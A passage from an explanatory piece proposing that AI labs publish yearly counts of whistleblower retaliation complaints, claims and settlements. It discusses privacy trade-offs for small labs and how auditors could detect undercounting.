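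Yearly counts would do the most to correct the public record. A useful report would give separate figures for:

- retaliation complaints made inside the company;
- claims filed in court, in arbitration and with agencies;
- settlements, including those reached before anyone filed a claim;
- settlements that restrict what the employee may say about the facts.

If a lab reported 12 disputes, outsiders who knew of three could calculate a visibility rate of 25 per cent instead of guessing. Similar reporting is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

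At a small lab, though, a count of one case might identify the employee involved. Three-year totals or ranges such as "one to five" would reduce this risk but make small labs harder to compare. Publishing counts could also make honest labs look worse, because a lab that encourages complaints and records them carefully will report more than one whose employees are afraid to speak.

A lab that wanted to report few retaliation disputes could classify Joan's case as a performance dispute, or offer her generous severance before she used the word "retaliation". Clear definitions would make the first tactic harder. To detect the second, an independent auditor could compare the lab's count with its payments to departing employees and ask about unusually large ones.
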